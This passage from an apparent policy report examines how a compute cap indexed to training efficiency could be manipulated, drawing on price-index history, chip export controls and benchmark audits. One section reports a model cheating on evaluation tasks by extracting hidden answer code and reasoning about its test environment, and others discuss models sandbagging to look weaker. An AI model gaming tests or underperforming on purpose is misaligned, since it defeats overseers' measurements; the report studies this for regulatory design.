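Secrecy is a harder problem, because the leader has no reason to publish its recipe and an inspector who learned about it would have to keep it confidential. Even then, changes in the cap could reveal that the recipe exists. If the cap fell twentyfold when the best published recipe implied only a tenfold fall, rivals would know that someone had a recipe twice as efficient, and might try harder to find it.

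The best published recipe is a practical starting point, because a regulator can reproduce it in trial runs and developers that fall behind it can recover some of the lost performance by adopting it. A cap based only on published methods would still be too high for the leader, so the regulator could divide it again by a margin for secret progress. In the example, a margin of 2 would be exactly right and would lower the cap from 10^23 to 5 × 10^22 FLOP.

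The margin should cover only how much the secret lead has grown since the base year. If private recipes were twice as efficient as published ones in the base year and still are, an index that compares published recipes at both dates needs no margin. Confidential tests of companies' recipes at y\* would show whether the lead has grown. Without them, the regulator would have to guess the margin, and a high guess would tighten the cap for developers who have no secret methods.

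## Strategic behaviour by developers being measured

Confidential tests can show how far ahead a company's undisclosed training methods are only if the company does its best on them, and a cap that tightens with measured efficiency gives it a reason not to. At present, developers want high scores. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer et al., 2026) cites evidence that a model's leaderboard rank correlates with its commercial adoption. Under K_t = K_0 / E_t, however, a developer that reaches y\* with unusually little computation lowers everyone's cap, including its own, so it would want to appear inefficient to the regulator while still showing customers a strong model.

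Measured efficiency depends on FLOP as well as on scores, so a developer could hide a gain by overstating its FLOP, without making its model look any worse. For example, a developer that reached y\* with 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP could report 10^24 and hide a fourfold gain. Inspectors enforcing a cap look for runs that were larger than declared, but those compiling the index would also have to look for runs that were smaller. Erben and colleagues suggest checking declarations by comparing the hardware-based count with the parameter-based one. Honest counts can differ by a factor of two, so that check could miss an exaggeration of about the same size.

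### The ratchet effect

Economists know this problem from central planning. *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* (Bhaskar) recounts that when a Soviet factory met or exceeded its target, planners raised the target for later years, which gave its manager less reason to make an effort. *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) treats this as a problem over many periods, in which the manager weighs the reward for doing well now against harder targets later. *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983) points out that the firm generally knows more than the planner about what it can produce, which is why the planner can't simply set the right target.

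A two-year example shows how the ratchet would work under a training cap. The cap starts at 10^24 FLOP, and one developer finds a recipe that cuts the computation needed at every scale to a quarter. The regulator bases the year 2 cap on the best recipe it sees in year 1. Each doubling of effective compute above 10^24 FLOP earns the developer $100 million in year 1 and, because the market has grown, $150 million in year 2.

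| What the developer does in year 1 | Measured E | Cap in year 2 (FLOP) | Profit in year 1 ($ million) | Profit in year 2 ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses and reveals the full 4x gain | 4 | 2.5 × 10^23 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Uses and reveals a 2x gain | 2 | 5 × 10^23 | 100 | 150 | 250 |
| Keeps the old recipe | 1 | 10^24 | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| Uses the new recipe but shows the regulator the old one | 1 | 10^24 | 200 | 300 | 500 |

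If the developer can't use a gain without revealing it, its total profit is

v_1 × log2(r) + v_2 × log2(g / r)

where g is the true gain, r is the part it reveals, and v_1 and v_2 are the values of a doubling in each year. Revealing another doubling earns v_1 now and loses v_2 next year, so the developer hides everything when v_2 is larger. The cap then stays at 10^24 FLOP in year 2, and the developer trains a model with four times the intended effective compute. In the table's last row it does so in both years.

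Laboratory experiments provide good evidence that people respond to such incentives, but the evidence on managers is less certain. Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, observed substantial ratchet effects in experiments, which almost disappeared when they introduced labour-market competition. Matejka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer (2020), in *The Ratchet Effect*, warn that the tests in earlier empirical studies can find an effect where there is none. Labour-market competition has no close equivalent here. A worker can leave an employer that keeps raising targets, but a developer can escape its regulator only by moving abroad. Competition for customers could still help. If holding back a better model for a year meant losing customers for good, v_1 would exceed v_2 and the developer would use the gain at once.

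### Developers who want a tighter cap

Some developers would gain from a higher index because it would lower the cap. A company that sells small models trained with 10^22 FLOP loses nothing when the cap falls from 10^23 to 5 × 10^22, but its larger rivals lose half their computation. A company with a strong model from before the cap might also welcome a limit that stops newcomers from matching it. A company with enough money to replace FLOP with expert-made data might welcome a lower cap too.

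A developer that wanted to raise the index could train a small model on the test questions or report less computation than it used. If the index is based on best practice, one false record would be enough to raise it. The regulator therefore can't assume that developers' reports all err in the same direction, and can't correct them with a standard margin.

### The French index of 213 articles

France provides a precedent for people manipulating a published basket because a legal obligation depended on it. In March 1950, its statistical office, INSEE, began publishing an index of 213 articles, with a detailed list of the items and their weights. The government tied the minimum wage to this index in July 1952. According to *Du SMIG au SMIC* (Gautié, 2020), the wage rose automatically once the index had risen by more than 5 per cent since the last adjustment, provided that at least four months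 had passed.

Rempp's *L'expérience française des indices de prix à la consommation* describes how the French authorities controlled the prices of items listed in the index much more tightly than other prices, and more tightly in Paris, where INSEE collected its data, than in the provinces. This "politique de l'indice", as the French called it, was most marked from 1955 to 1957. Narrow item definitions made it easier. The item for wine was a corked red table wine of 10 per cent alcohol, so holding down the price of that one wine held down the index for the whole category.

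In 1957 the government lowered the trigger to 2 per cent and created a separate index for the minimum wage alone, made up of 179 articles that it chose itself. Gautié reports that the government managed to influence the prices of 90 of them during the stabilisation plan of 1963. The general index replaced the separate index in 1966.

Rempp thinks the bias in the 213-article index was much smaller than people first believed, but that the episode discredited INSEE's figures for years. He directed the index's 1970 revision, so he was not a neutral observer. Rouchet, who has also written about the history of the French indices, notes that Rempp emphasises the problems of tying wages to prices. But Gautié's account of the 1963 plan, which cites a 1966 newspaper report, describes the same kind of interference.

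INSEE responded by making the index harder to target. It defined items more broadly, so the corked red became "ordinary wine", and in 1962 it extended price collection from the Paris area to all French towns. The 1971 reform replaced 259 articles with about 1,000 narrower varieties, allowed INSEE to change the list every year and kept most of it confidential.

A training cap could repeat two of the original mistakes. If the regulator published the tasks in its index, developers could deliberately underperform on only those tasks. If it adjusted the cap only after the index had doubled, a developer with a 2.1x efficiency gain would have a strong reason to show a gain of only 1.9x.

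### Chips designed around a threshold

The US export controls on AI chips show that companies can get around a published metric without hiding anything. In October 2022, the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of chips that both exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more and had a processing score of at least 4,800. The score is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing speed but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second. It later made a similar version of the H100, the H800.

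In October 2023, the department dropped the data-exchange condition and added a limit on performance density, the processing score divided by the chip's area. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has a much lower processing score than the H100 but faster memory. The department extended its licence requirement to the H20 in April 2025.

Each time, Nvidia gave up the feature that gained it legal room with the least loss to its customers. Developers under a cap would look for similar trade-offs. If the index measured coding and biology but not persuasion, they could shift their research towards persuasion, where real gains would not raise the index. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) models developers this way, as companies that divide costly investment among capabilities in response to a common evaluation. Corrections can also be slow. The first correction to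 the chip rules took a year, and by then customers had already bought chips designed for the old rule.

### How AI tests have held up under pressure

AI tests are already unreliable enough to distort an index, although developers currently mostly want high scores on them. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from public software projects, was a standard measure of coding ability. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined 138 problems that one of the company's models didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of the 138, or about 16 per cent of the whole benchmark. Many of the flawed problems had tests that rejected correct answers, for example because a program didn't use a function name that the problem had never mentioned.

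OpenAI also found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original solution or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Its own GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible, which account for 6.2 percentage points of its score. These findings don't show that any developer deliberately trained on the test, because the problems and solutions had been public for years.

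OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement and then audited it too. The best models' scores on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. Some of the broken tasks reject good answers and others accept incomplete ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. A regulator that had used SWE-bench Pro to measure progress over those eight months couldn't have said how much of the rise came from ability.

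A cap could also distort the efficiency index by giving developers a reason to remove test questions from their training data. Suppose that base-year models had seen many of the questions and scored as well as models trained without them using twice the computation. If developers removed the questions once the cap applied and the true index were 9, the regulator would measure 4.5 and set the cap at 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP instead of 1.1 × 10^23. Testing base-year and later models on new questions would avoid this error.

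Developers can also influence a result by choosing which models to submit. Chatbot Arena ranks models by asking users which of two anonymous answers they prefer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let some companies test many versions privately and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. To measure the advantage, the team submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Several members of the team work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. The margins of error overlap in both comparisons, but a company that can choose which score to publish can benefit even from noise, and under a cap it would choose the lowest.

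Rules designed to stop developers from inflating their scores may fail when developers want low scores instead. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes that each developer rank its own models. If users' votes contradict that ranking, all the models involved get the lowest of their scores, which removes the benefit of submitting copies. A developer that wanted a low score could exploit this by ranking a weak model above a strong one. For a cap, the regulator would have to assign the highest score instead.

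The way a regulator combines tasks also affects how easily a developer can manipulate the result. Gordienko and colleagues calculated how many tasks a developer would have to train on to reach first place on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 24 reasoning tasks with results for 4,507 models. The median was 13 tasks if the leaderboard averaged scores, and 22 if it counted how often a model beat each of the others. Pushing a result down can be much easier. If y\* is a list of minimum scores, a model misses the level by failing only one. An index based on the largest gain across tasks is harder to lower when several tasks show similar gains, because the developer has to hide all of them.

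### A model that cheats

Models can distort a test even if their developers don't intend it. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated on the tasks used to estimate its time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

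| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon (hours) | 95% interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Leave them out | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 | beyond the suite's reliable range |

The scoring rule changes the estimate by a factor of more than 20, and METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which is sensible when developers want high scores. Under a cap, this rule would help a developer whose model cheated on tasks it could have solved honestly, because the failures would make the developer's recipe look less efficient. A regulator could close the loophole and let the model try again, then treat the result as missing if the model still cheated.

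A developer could also submit a model that deliberately performs below its ability. A tester can't tell from low scores alone whether a model is unable to do a task or merely didn't do it. METR also observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about the evaluation environment, so a regulator can't assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use.

### Defences and their costs

Secrecy worked against the French practice because holding down every price in the country would have been far more expensive than holding down 213. Secret tasks are less effective against a developer that wants to look weak, since it can do badly on a test without knowing the questions. They still prevent developers from training on the answers or neglecting only the measured tasks. To detect general underperformance, the regulator could buy access to released models as an ordinary customer, much as price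 collectors visit shops. A company that weakened its product to mislead the regulator would lose sales. These purchases wouldn't reveal a recipe that the company used only for internal models.

Independent testers need legal rights as well as technical skill. OpenAI gave METR access to the model's unedited reasoning and to a version without its usual safeguards, but a confidentiality agreement required METR to get OpenAI's approval for its post. METR says this review didn't change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI could have blocked conclusions that relied on private information. A regulator would need the right to test models and use the results without the developer's permission.

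Rewards could offset the ratchet. In the example, a developer that can't use its recipe secretly would reveal it for any payment above $100 million. If it could use the recipe secretly, either the payment or the expected penalty would have to exceed $300 million. With a 10 per cent chance of detection, the fine would have to be more than $3 billion. Protection for whistleblowers, which Erben and colleagues discuss as a way to verify training runs, would raise the chance of detection. But large payments would also encourage people to search for efficiency gains, the research that MIRI wants to restrict. Letting the developer keep its old cap for a year would cost no public money, but would allow it to train at four times the intended effective compute.

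The ratchet effect disappears if the regulator commits to a path of future caps that doesn't depend on what developers reveal, but the caps would then be less accurate. If true efficiency rose sixfold each year while the cap fell only threefold, the cap would be four times too high after two years. The incentive to hide efficiency gains would also return as soon as developers expected the regulator to revise the path.

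An index based on many developers weakens each one's incentive to hide efficiency gains. Suppose the regulator in the two-year example took a geometric mean across ten developers, and only one of them made progress. Revealing its 4x gain would raise the index by a factor of only 1.15, so that developer would earn $470 million by revealing the gain, compared with $300 million by keeping the old recipe. But the cap would be 8.7 × 10^23 FLOP, whereas a cap adjusted for the best recipe would be 2.5 × 10^23.

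The regulator could instead set each developer's cap from the other developers' results. In the earlier example with five developers, the leader's 20x gain would lower its rivals' caps to 5 × 10^22 FLOP, while its own cap would be 10^23 FLOP, based on the runner-up's 10x gain. Revealing its gain would no longer lower the leader's own cap. The leader might even exaggerate the gain, since doing so would lower only its rivals' caps. The most efficient developer would also have the highest cap.

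The regulator's own trial runs avoid most of these incentives, because no developer controls the recipe, the FLOP count or the test. These runs should supply the main series, even though they cannot include secret recipes. Developers' confidential results would then affect only the margin for secret progress, which limits what a developer could gain by misreporting.

### A secret basket and a predictable cap

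A developer has to know the legal limit before it commits money to a training run. It may also want to forecast next year's limit, and to challenge the figure in court if it thinks the regulator has made a mistake. All of this is easier if the tasks used to measure efficiency are public, but publishing them also makes the measurement easier to manipulate.

INSEE, the French statistics office, publishes its weights for 305 categories of spending but keeps the list of about a thousand varieties confidential to prevent manipulation, according to a government reply published by the Assemblée nationale. For a training cap, the regulator could similarly publish y\*, the kinds of task, their weights, the formula and the date of each adjustment, and keep the questions secret. Developers would know the current cap exactly but could forecast the next one only roughly, so the regulator should announce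 each cap well before it takes effect.

Secrecy makes errors harder to find. OpenAI could audit SWE-bench Pro because 731 of its tasks were public. If 30 per cent of the tasks in a secret basket were broken, developers would see only the resulting cap. Secrecy can also cause distrust. In France, it led trade unions to suspect that the confidentiality rules applied only to them, and INSEE eventually relaxed the rules somewhat.

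Publishing retired questions would let outsiders check past results, but the check would come too late for a developer that had already cancelled a training run. Independent auditors with access to the current questions could check them before each adjustment, and a court could appoint its own expert under the same confidentiality rules. Each additional reader increases the risk of a leak, so the regulator would also need tested questions in reserve to replace any that became known.

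## Revising the index after training runs have been approved

Auditors who check the tests before each adjustment will miss some errors, and developers may train models under the wrong cap before anyone notices. Price statisticians also discover mistakes after people have acted on their figures. A government that underpaid pensioners because of such a mistake can send them the difference, but a regulator can't undo a training run so easily.

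### Why an estimate changes

A regulator may revise a past year's index because a company discloses late how much computation a model took, auditors find broken test questions, or researchers develop a better method. A change of method can have a large effect. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments put total progress from 2012 to 2023 at 3,360x, whereas the earlier regression implied 22,000x.

A recipe invented in year 3 lowers F_3(y\*) and leaves F_2(y\*) unchanged, so the index for year 2 needs no revision. But if a company turns out to have secretly had that recipe in year 2, the index for year 2 was too low and the cap too high. If the regulator instead learns that somebody could already get more out of K_0 FLOP in the base year, y\* is higher than it thought and the cap should rise.

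Trial runs tend to produce revisions in one direction. A run that reaches y\* with 10^23 FLOP shows that 10^23 is enough, but not that less would fail. Further experiments with year 2's methods can only lower the smallest amount of compute known to reach y\*, so unless the test was wrong, any revision will raise the index for year 2 and lower its cap.

Revisions can raise or lower estimates based on a trend, and economists have studied how much this matters for policy. Croushore and Stark (2001), in *A Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists*, collected US economic figures as they stood at successive dates, so that researchers could see what policymakers had known at the time. Orphanides (2001), in *Monetary Policy Rules Based on Real-Time Data*, tested a formula that sets the interest rate from inflation and the output gap, the difference between actual and potential output. The rates it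 recommended using the data available at the time differed considerably from those using revised data.

Orphanides and van Norden (2002), in *The Unreliability of Output-Gap Estimates in Real Time*, found that revisions to the output gap were about as large as the gap itself. Most of the problem came from estimating a trend at its latest point, where there are no later observations. Corrections to the published data contributed less. A cap based on a fitted efficiency trend would have the same weakness, since the regulator always needs the latest value. The regulator should store every edition of its index, with the data and code behind it, so that after some years the record would show how large the errors in first estimates typically are.

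### Final and provisional figures

The main US consumer price indices are final when the BLS issues them. According to the BLS's *Handbook of Methods*, this is because pensions, tax brackets and private contracts follow these indices, so revisions can be costly. The policy is practical because the bureau's own staff collect almost all the prices in time. A regulator that relied on developers' disclosures would often receive its data late.

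The chained index, the C-CPI-U, needs figures on current spending, which take longer to arrive. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) therefore publishes it in provisional form, revises it three times at quarterly intervals, and makes it final 10 to 12 months after first publication. In 2015, the BLS shortened the wait by an average of 11 months and adopted a formula whose first estimates are closer to the final ones. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Chained Consumer Price Index*, linking benefits to this index would mean either waiting for the final number or paying on estimates that could change up to two years later. Congress nevertheless moved income-tax brackets to the chained index in 2017, and the Tax Policy Center's *How the Pandemic Affected the TCJA's Shift to A Chained CPI Index* describes the initial, intermediate and final versions involved in the tax calculation.

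Governments revise national accounts for much longer. The US government publishes a first estimate of quarterly GDP about a month after the quarter ends and two more in the following two months. It then revises the figures every year and overhauls them about every five years. Few payments depend directly on one quarter's GDP, so these revisions cause little disruption.

A regulator could publish two series, a legal index that is final when published and a research index that remains open to revision. Developers could then rely on the published legal value. The regulator would base each new legal value on the best current research estimate of E_t, because multiplying last year's legal value by this year's change would carry old errors forward.

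The regulator would still need a rule for correcting serious errors in the legal index between editions. The BLS corrects a past CPI figure if the published 12-month change falls outside a 90 per cent confidence interval around the corrected one. That test suits an index with small errors, but efficiency estimates are much less certain. The Rosetta team's estimates run from 1x to 50x a year, so the index after two years could be anywhere from 1 to 2,500. With a range that wide, a correction from 9 to 36 would fail the BLS test, although it would cut the cap to a quarter of its previous level. A threshold based on the cap in FLOP would work better, such as making any correction that changes the cap by more than a factor of 1.5.

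The law should also specify what happens if no new figure is published. When the BLS did not publish a CPI for October 2025, the US Treasury still had to calculate payments on its inflation-linked bonds. Tipswatch's *Synthetic calculation results in 0.25% inflation for October* (2025), a post on a blog about these bonds, explains that the Treasury followed a written procedure and derived a substitute from the last available 12-month change. A cap regulator could likewise extrapolate from the last measured efficiency gain. If the cap stayed unchanged instead, developers would benefit from delaying the data.

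### A correction in the United States and a delay in Britain

In September 2000, the BLS announced an error in the software that calculated rents for the CPI. *Revisions in January to August 2000 CPI Data* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2000) explains that the program adjusted rents when a home's air conditioning changed. When a home gained central air conditioning, the program correctly subtracted its value from the new rent. When a home lost it, the program subtracted the value instead of adding it. The error began in January 1999, and an analyst noticed it in June 2000 while reviewing one home's records.

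The BLS reissued the consumer price index for January to August 2000, which raised measured inflation over that period from 2.6 to 2.7 per cent. It did not revise the 1999 figures because the error in the overall index did not exceed 0.1 points in any month. The bureau had last revised the national all-items index in 1974.

That small error still affected pensions. Social Security's annual increase compares average prices in July, August and September with those in the same months a year earlier. *Adjustments for Consumer Price Index Computation Error for 1999* (OMB, 2001), from the White House budget office, gives the corrected figures. Of those three months, only September's figure changed, by 0.1 points. After rounding, the error lowered the increase from 2.5 per cent to 2.4. Congress required agencies to make up the shortfall, and the Social Security Administration (2001) announced one-time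 payments to about 50 million people. Most would receive up to $19, or $1 for each month from January 2000 to July 2001.

The government thus compensated people for an error that the statistical office considered too small to correct. By contrast, if the BLS revises the CPI, the U.S. Treasury (2005) still uses the figure first reported to value its inflation-indexed savings bonds. A regulator could likewise decide separately whether to correct the index, whether to reopen past approvals and whether to compensate anyone.

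In the United Kingdom, contracts have helped keep a faulty index in use. For many goods, the Retail Prices Index (RPI) takes an arithmetic mean of price changes, an average that fails the time-reversal test and tends to overstate inflation. A 2010 change in how statisticians collected clothing prices made the overstatement worse. In January 2013, the National Statistician concluded that the formula did not meet international standards but recommended keeping it, because the index's users, including holders of inflation-linked government bonds, valued continuity. The UK Statistics Authority withdrew the RPI's status as a National Statistic two months later.

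The government and the authority later agreed to bring the RPI into line with a better index from February 2030, seventeen years after the official finding. By then, new RPI figures will no longer affect payments on the last bond with special protection against damaging changes to the RPI. Training approvals could create similar pressure if companies raised money on the promise of a particular formula. A law could reduce that pressure by stating from the start that the regulator may improve the method and by making unused approvals expire.

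### Corrections to AI measurements

Organisations that measure AI capabilities already correct their published results. The update log in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* records a correction on 3 March 2026. METR fits an S-shaped curve to each model's success on tasks of different lengths, and its software had included a penalty that made every curve slightly too flat. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that removing the penalty cut recent models' 50 per cent time horizons by up to 20 per cent. The change affected earlier models less, so the measured progress from earlier to recent models also fell.

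A hypothetical conversion from time horizons to an efficiency index shows how such a correction could affect a cap. If the horizon rose with the square root of computation, cutting only current models' horizons by 20 per cent would lower the index by 36 per cent. An index of 9 would fall to 5.8, and a cap of 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP would rise to 1.7 × 10^23.

Other reasonable choices would have changed the results by more than the mistake did. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, but on private tasks alone it was 7 hours 11 minutes. Adjusting for errors in the estimated length of tasks gave 7 hours 38 minutes, though METR considers this adjustment very uncertain. METR also altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, and the estimate fell to 9 hours. The altered results were strictly better, but removing the failures on easy tasks made the fitted curve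 steeper, so it crossed 50 per cent at a shorter task length. A regulator should check that its own formula can't lower a model's rating because the model passed more tests.

METR finds that estimates from reasonable alternative curves mostly fall within its published intervals, and thinks the choice of tasks matters more than the choice of curve. New tasks can narrow those intervals. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate when METR enlarged its test suite by 34 per cent in January.

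Epoch AI's correction of FrontierMath affected a larger share of the test. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, released on 12 June, corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42 per cent of the original 350. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a marketing agency's blog post, reports that all scores rose but rankings stayed broadly the same.

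The cap could change even if the models' rankings did not. If wrong answer keys had mostly penalised models strong enough to solve the problems, correcting them would raise current models' scores more than base-year models' scores, and the efficiency index would rise. For the month between the two announcements, a regulator using FrontierMath would have known that its figures were wrong without having better ones. The BLS removes faulty figures from its database until it can replace them, but developers need to know the cap every day. The regulator could instead keep the published cap in force and suspend approvals for runs close to it.

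### A run approved under the wrong cap

Suppose the regulator first puts the index for year 2 at 9. The cap falls from 10^24 to 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, and the regulator approves a run of 10^23. A year later, it revises the year 2 index to 36. The cap should have been 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP, so the approved run was 3.6 times too large. The regulator thought it was allowing the equivalent of 9 × 10^23 base-year FLOP, but it allowed up to 3.6 × 10^24. The two index values correspond to gains of 3x and 6x a year, well within the range of published estimates.

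The case for letting the approval stand is that the developer obeyed the law and relied on an official figure. If approvals could lapse whenever the index changed, few companies would invest in a run near the cap. Reopening old approvals would also raise a concern of Erben and colleagues, that a lower threshold would cover many older models. The developer would lose little on computation, since a run of 10^23 FLOP costs about $100,000 at MIRI's price, but it may have spent far more on data and built a business on the model.

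How much harm the approved model adds depends on what people can already use. The MIRI draft leaves existing models in use, including DeepSeek-R1, which Scher and colleagues estimate took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. If the base year were 2025 and DeepSeek-R1 used that year's best recipe, the approved model would probably be no more capable than it. This would no longer hold if the index were revised to 100, because the same run would then be worth up to 10^25 base-year FLOP, more than DeepSeek-R1 used.

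A regulator could also restrict the model's use, for example by limiting who has access or banning further training. Under the MIRI draft's original limit of 10^23 FLOP for continuing an existing model, the developer could double the computation already spent. Restrictions work only while the developer controls the parameters, because once anyone can download them, the model remains available regardless of the law. The regulator could preserve its ability to restrict the model by forbidding release of the parameters until that year's research index is final. A delay of 10 to 12 months, as for the chained CPI, would be a serious burden on developers of open models.

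Now that the model exists, the regulator can test it directly against y\* to see whether there is any excess to deal with. Suppose the index rose to 36 because another company had a secret recipe, while this developer's own recipe had improved only 8x since the base year. Its run would equal 8 × 10^23 base-year FLOP, which is within the intended limit. If the revision instead came from an error in measuring the recipe this developer used, the model would probably fail that test. A pass would not be final, because the model could have underperformed deliberately, and later post-training could take it past y\*.

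Offsetting the excess in later approvals is less useful. The approved run exceeded the corrected cap by 7.2 × 10^22 FLOP, and the regulator could deduct that amount from the developer's future runs. But a weaker model next year does nothing about a stronger one that people are already using, whereas emitting a tonne less carbon dioxide next year makes up for emitting a tonne too many this year. The deduction would also punish the developer for the regulator's mistake.

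The best default is to treat the approval as lawful, ban further training until new tests of the model are complete, and restrict the model's use only if it exceeds y\*. The state could then compensate the developer, as the US government compensated pensioners. Compensation protects the developer's investment without leaving a dangerous model in use.

### Setting the cap from a cautious percentile

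A downward revision does less lasting damage than an upward one. If the index falls from 36 to 9, the regulator has wrongly refused a run of 10^23 FLOP and can approve it a year late. The developer may have lost customers, and the public has gone without a useful model, but nobody has to recall a model. This is a reason to base the cap on a high percentile of the estimated index instead of the median.

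In the table below, the true index follows a lognormal distribution with a median of 9 and a 10 per cent chance of exceeding 36. The last two columns give the base-year computation equivalent to a run at the cap, which should be 10^24 FLOP.

| Percentile used | Index | Cap (FLOP) | Chance that the cap is too loose | Equivalent if the true index is 9 | Equivalent if the true index is 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
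| 50th (median) | 9 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 50% | 10^24 | 4 × 10^24 |
| 75th | 19 | 5.4 × 10^22 | 25% | 4.8 × 10^23 | 1.9 × 10^24 |
| 90th | 36 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 10% | 2.5 × 10^23 | 10^24 |
| 95th | 53 | 1.9 × 10^22 | 5% | 1.7 × 10^23 | 6.8 × 10^23 |

If the regulator had set the cap at the 75th percentile or above, it would have refused the run of 10^23 FLOP. But if the true index is 9, a cap set at the 90th percentile limits every developer to a quarter of the intended effective compute. Developers lose capabilities that the original law allowed, and a strict cap gives them more reason to substitute uncounted inputs or train in secret.

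The right percentile depends on how the two kinds of error compare. Suppose each doubling by which the cap is too loose costs society c_L, and each doubling by which it is too tight costs c_T. Raising the percentile q further is worthwhile until the expected costs balance:

c_T × q = c_L × (1 − q)

q = c_L / (c_L + c_T)

If looseness does nine times as much harm as tightness, q is 0.9. If the harm from excess capability grows faster than this assumes, as it might near a catastrophic threshold, q should be higher.

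However, very high percentiles are hard to estimate. The main estimate by Ho and colleagues and their pool of ten model variants have similar medians, but at the 97.5th percentile the caps they imply after two years differ by a factor of more than a thousand. The regulator's choice of which sources of error to include would therefore largely determine the cap.

It should also apply the percentile once, to the total gain since the base year. If the uncertainty in the example came from two independent and equally uncertain yearly links, taking the 90th percentile of each would raise the index from 36 to about 64 and lower the cap to 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP.

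The regulator should publish the median alongside the legal value to show that the safety margin is a policy choice. Better measurement would loosen the cap even if the median stayed at 9. Halving the spread of the logarithm would lower the 90th percentile from 36 to 18 and double the cap to 5.6 × 10^22 FLOP. Developers would therefore have a reason to help the regulator measure accurately.
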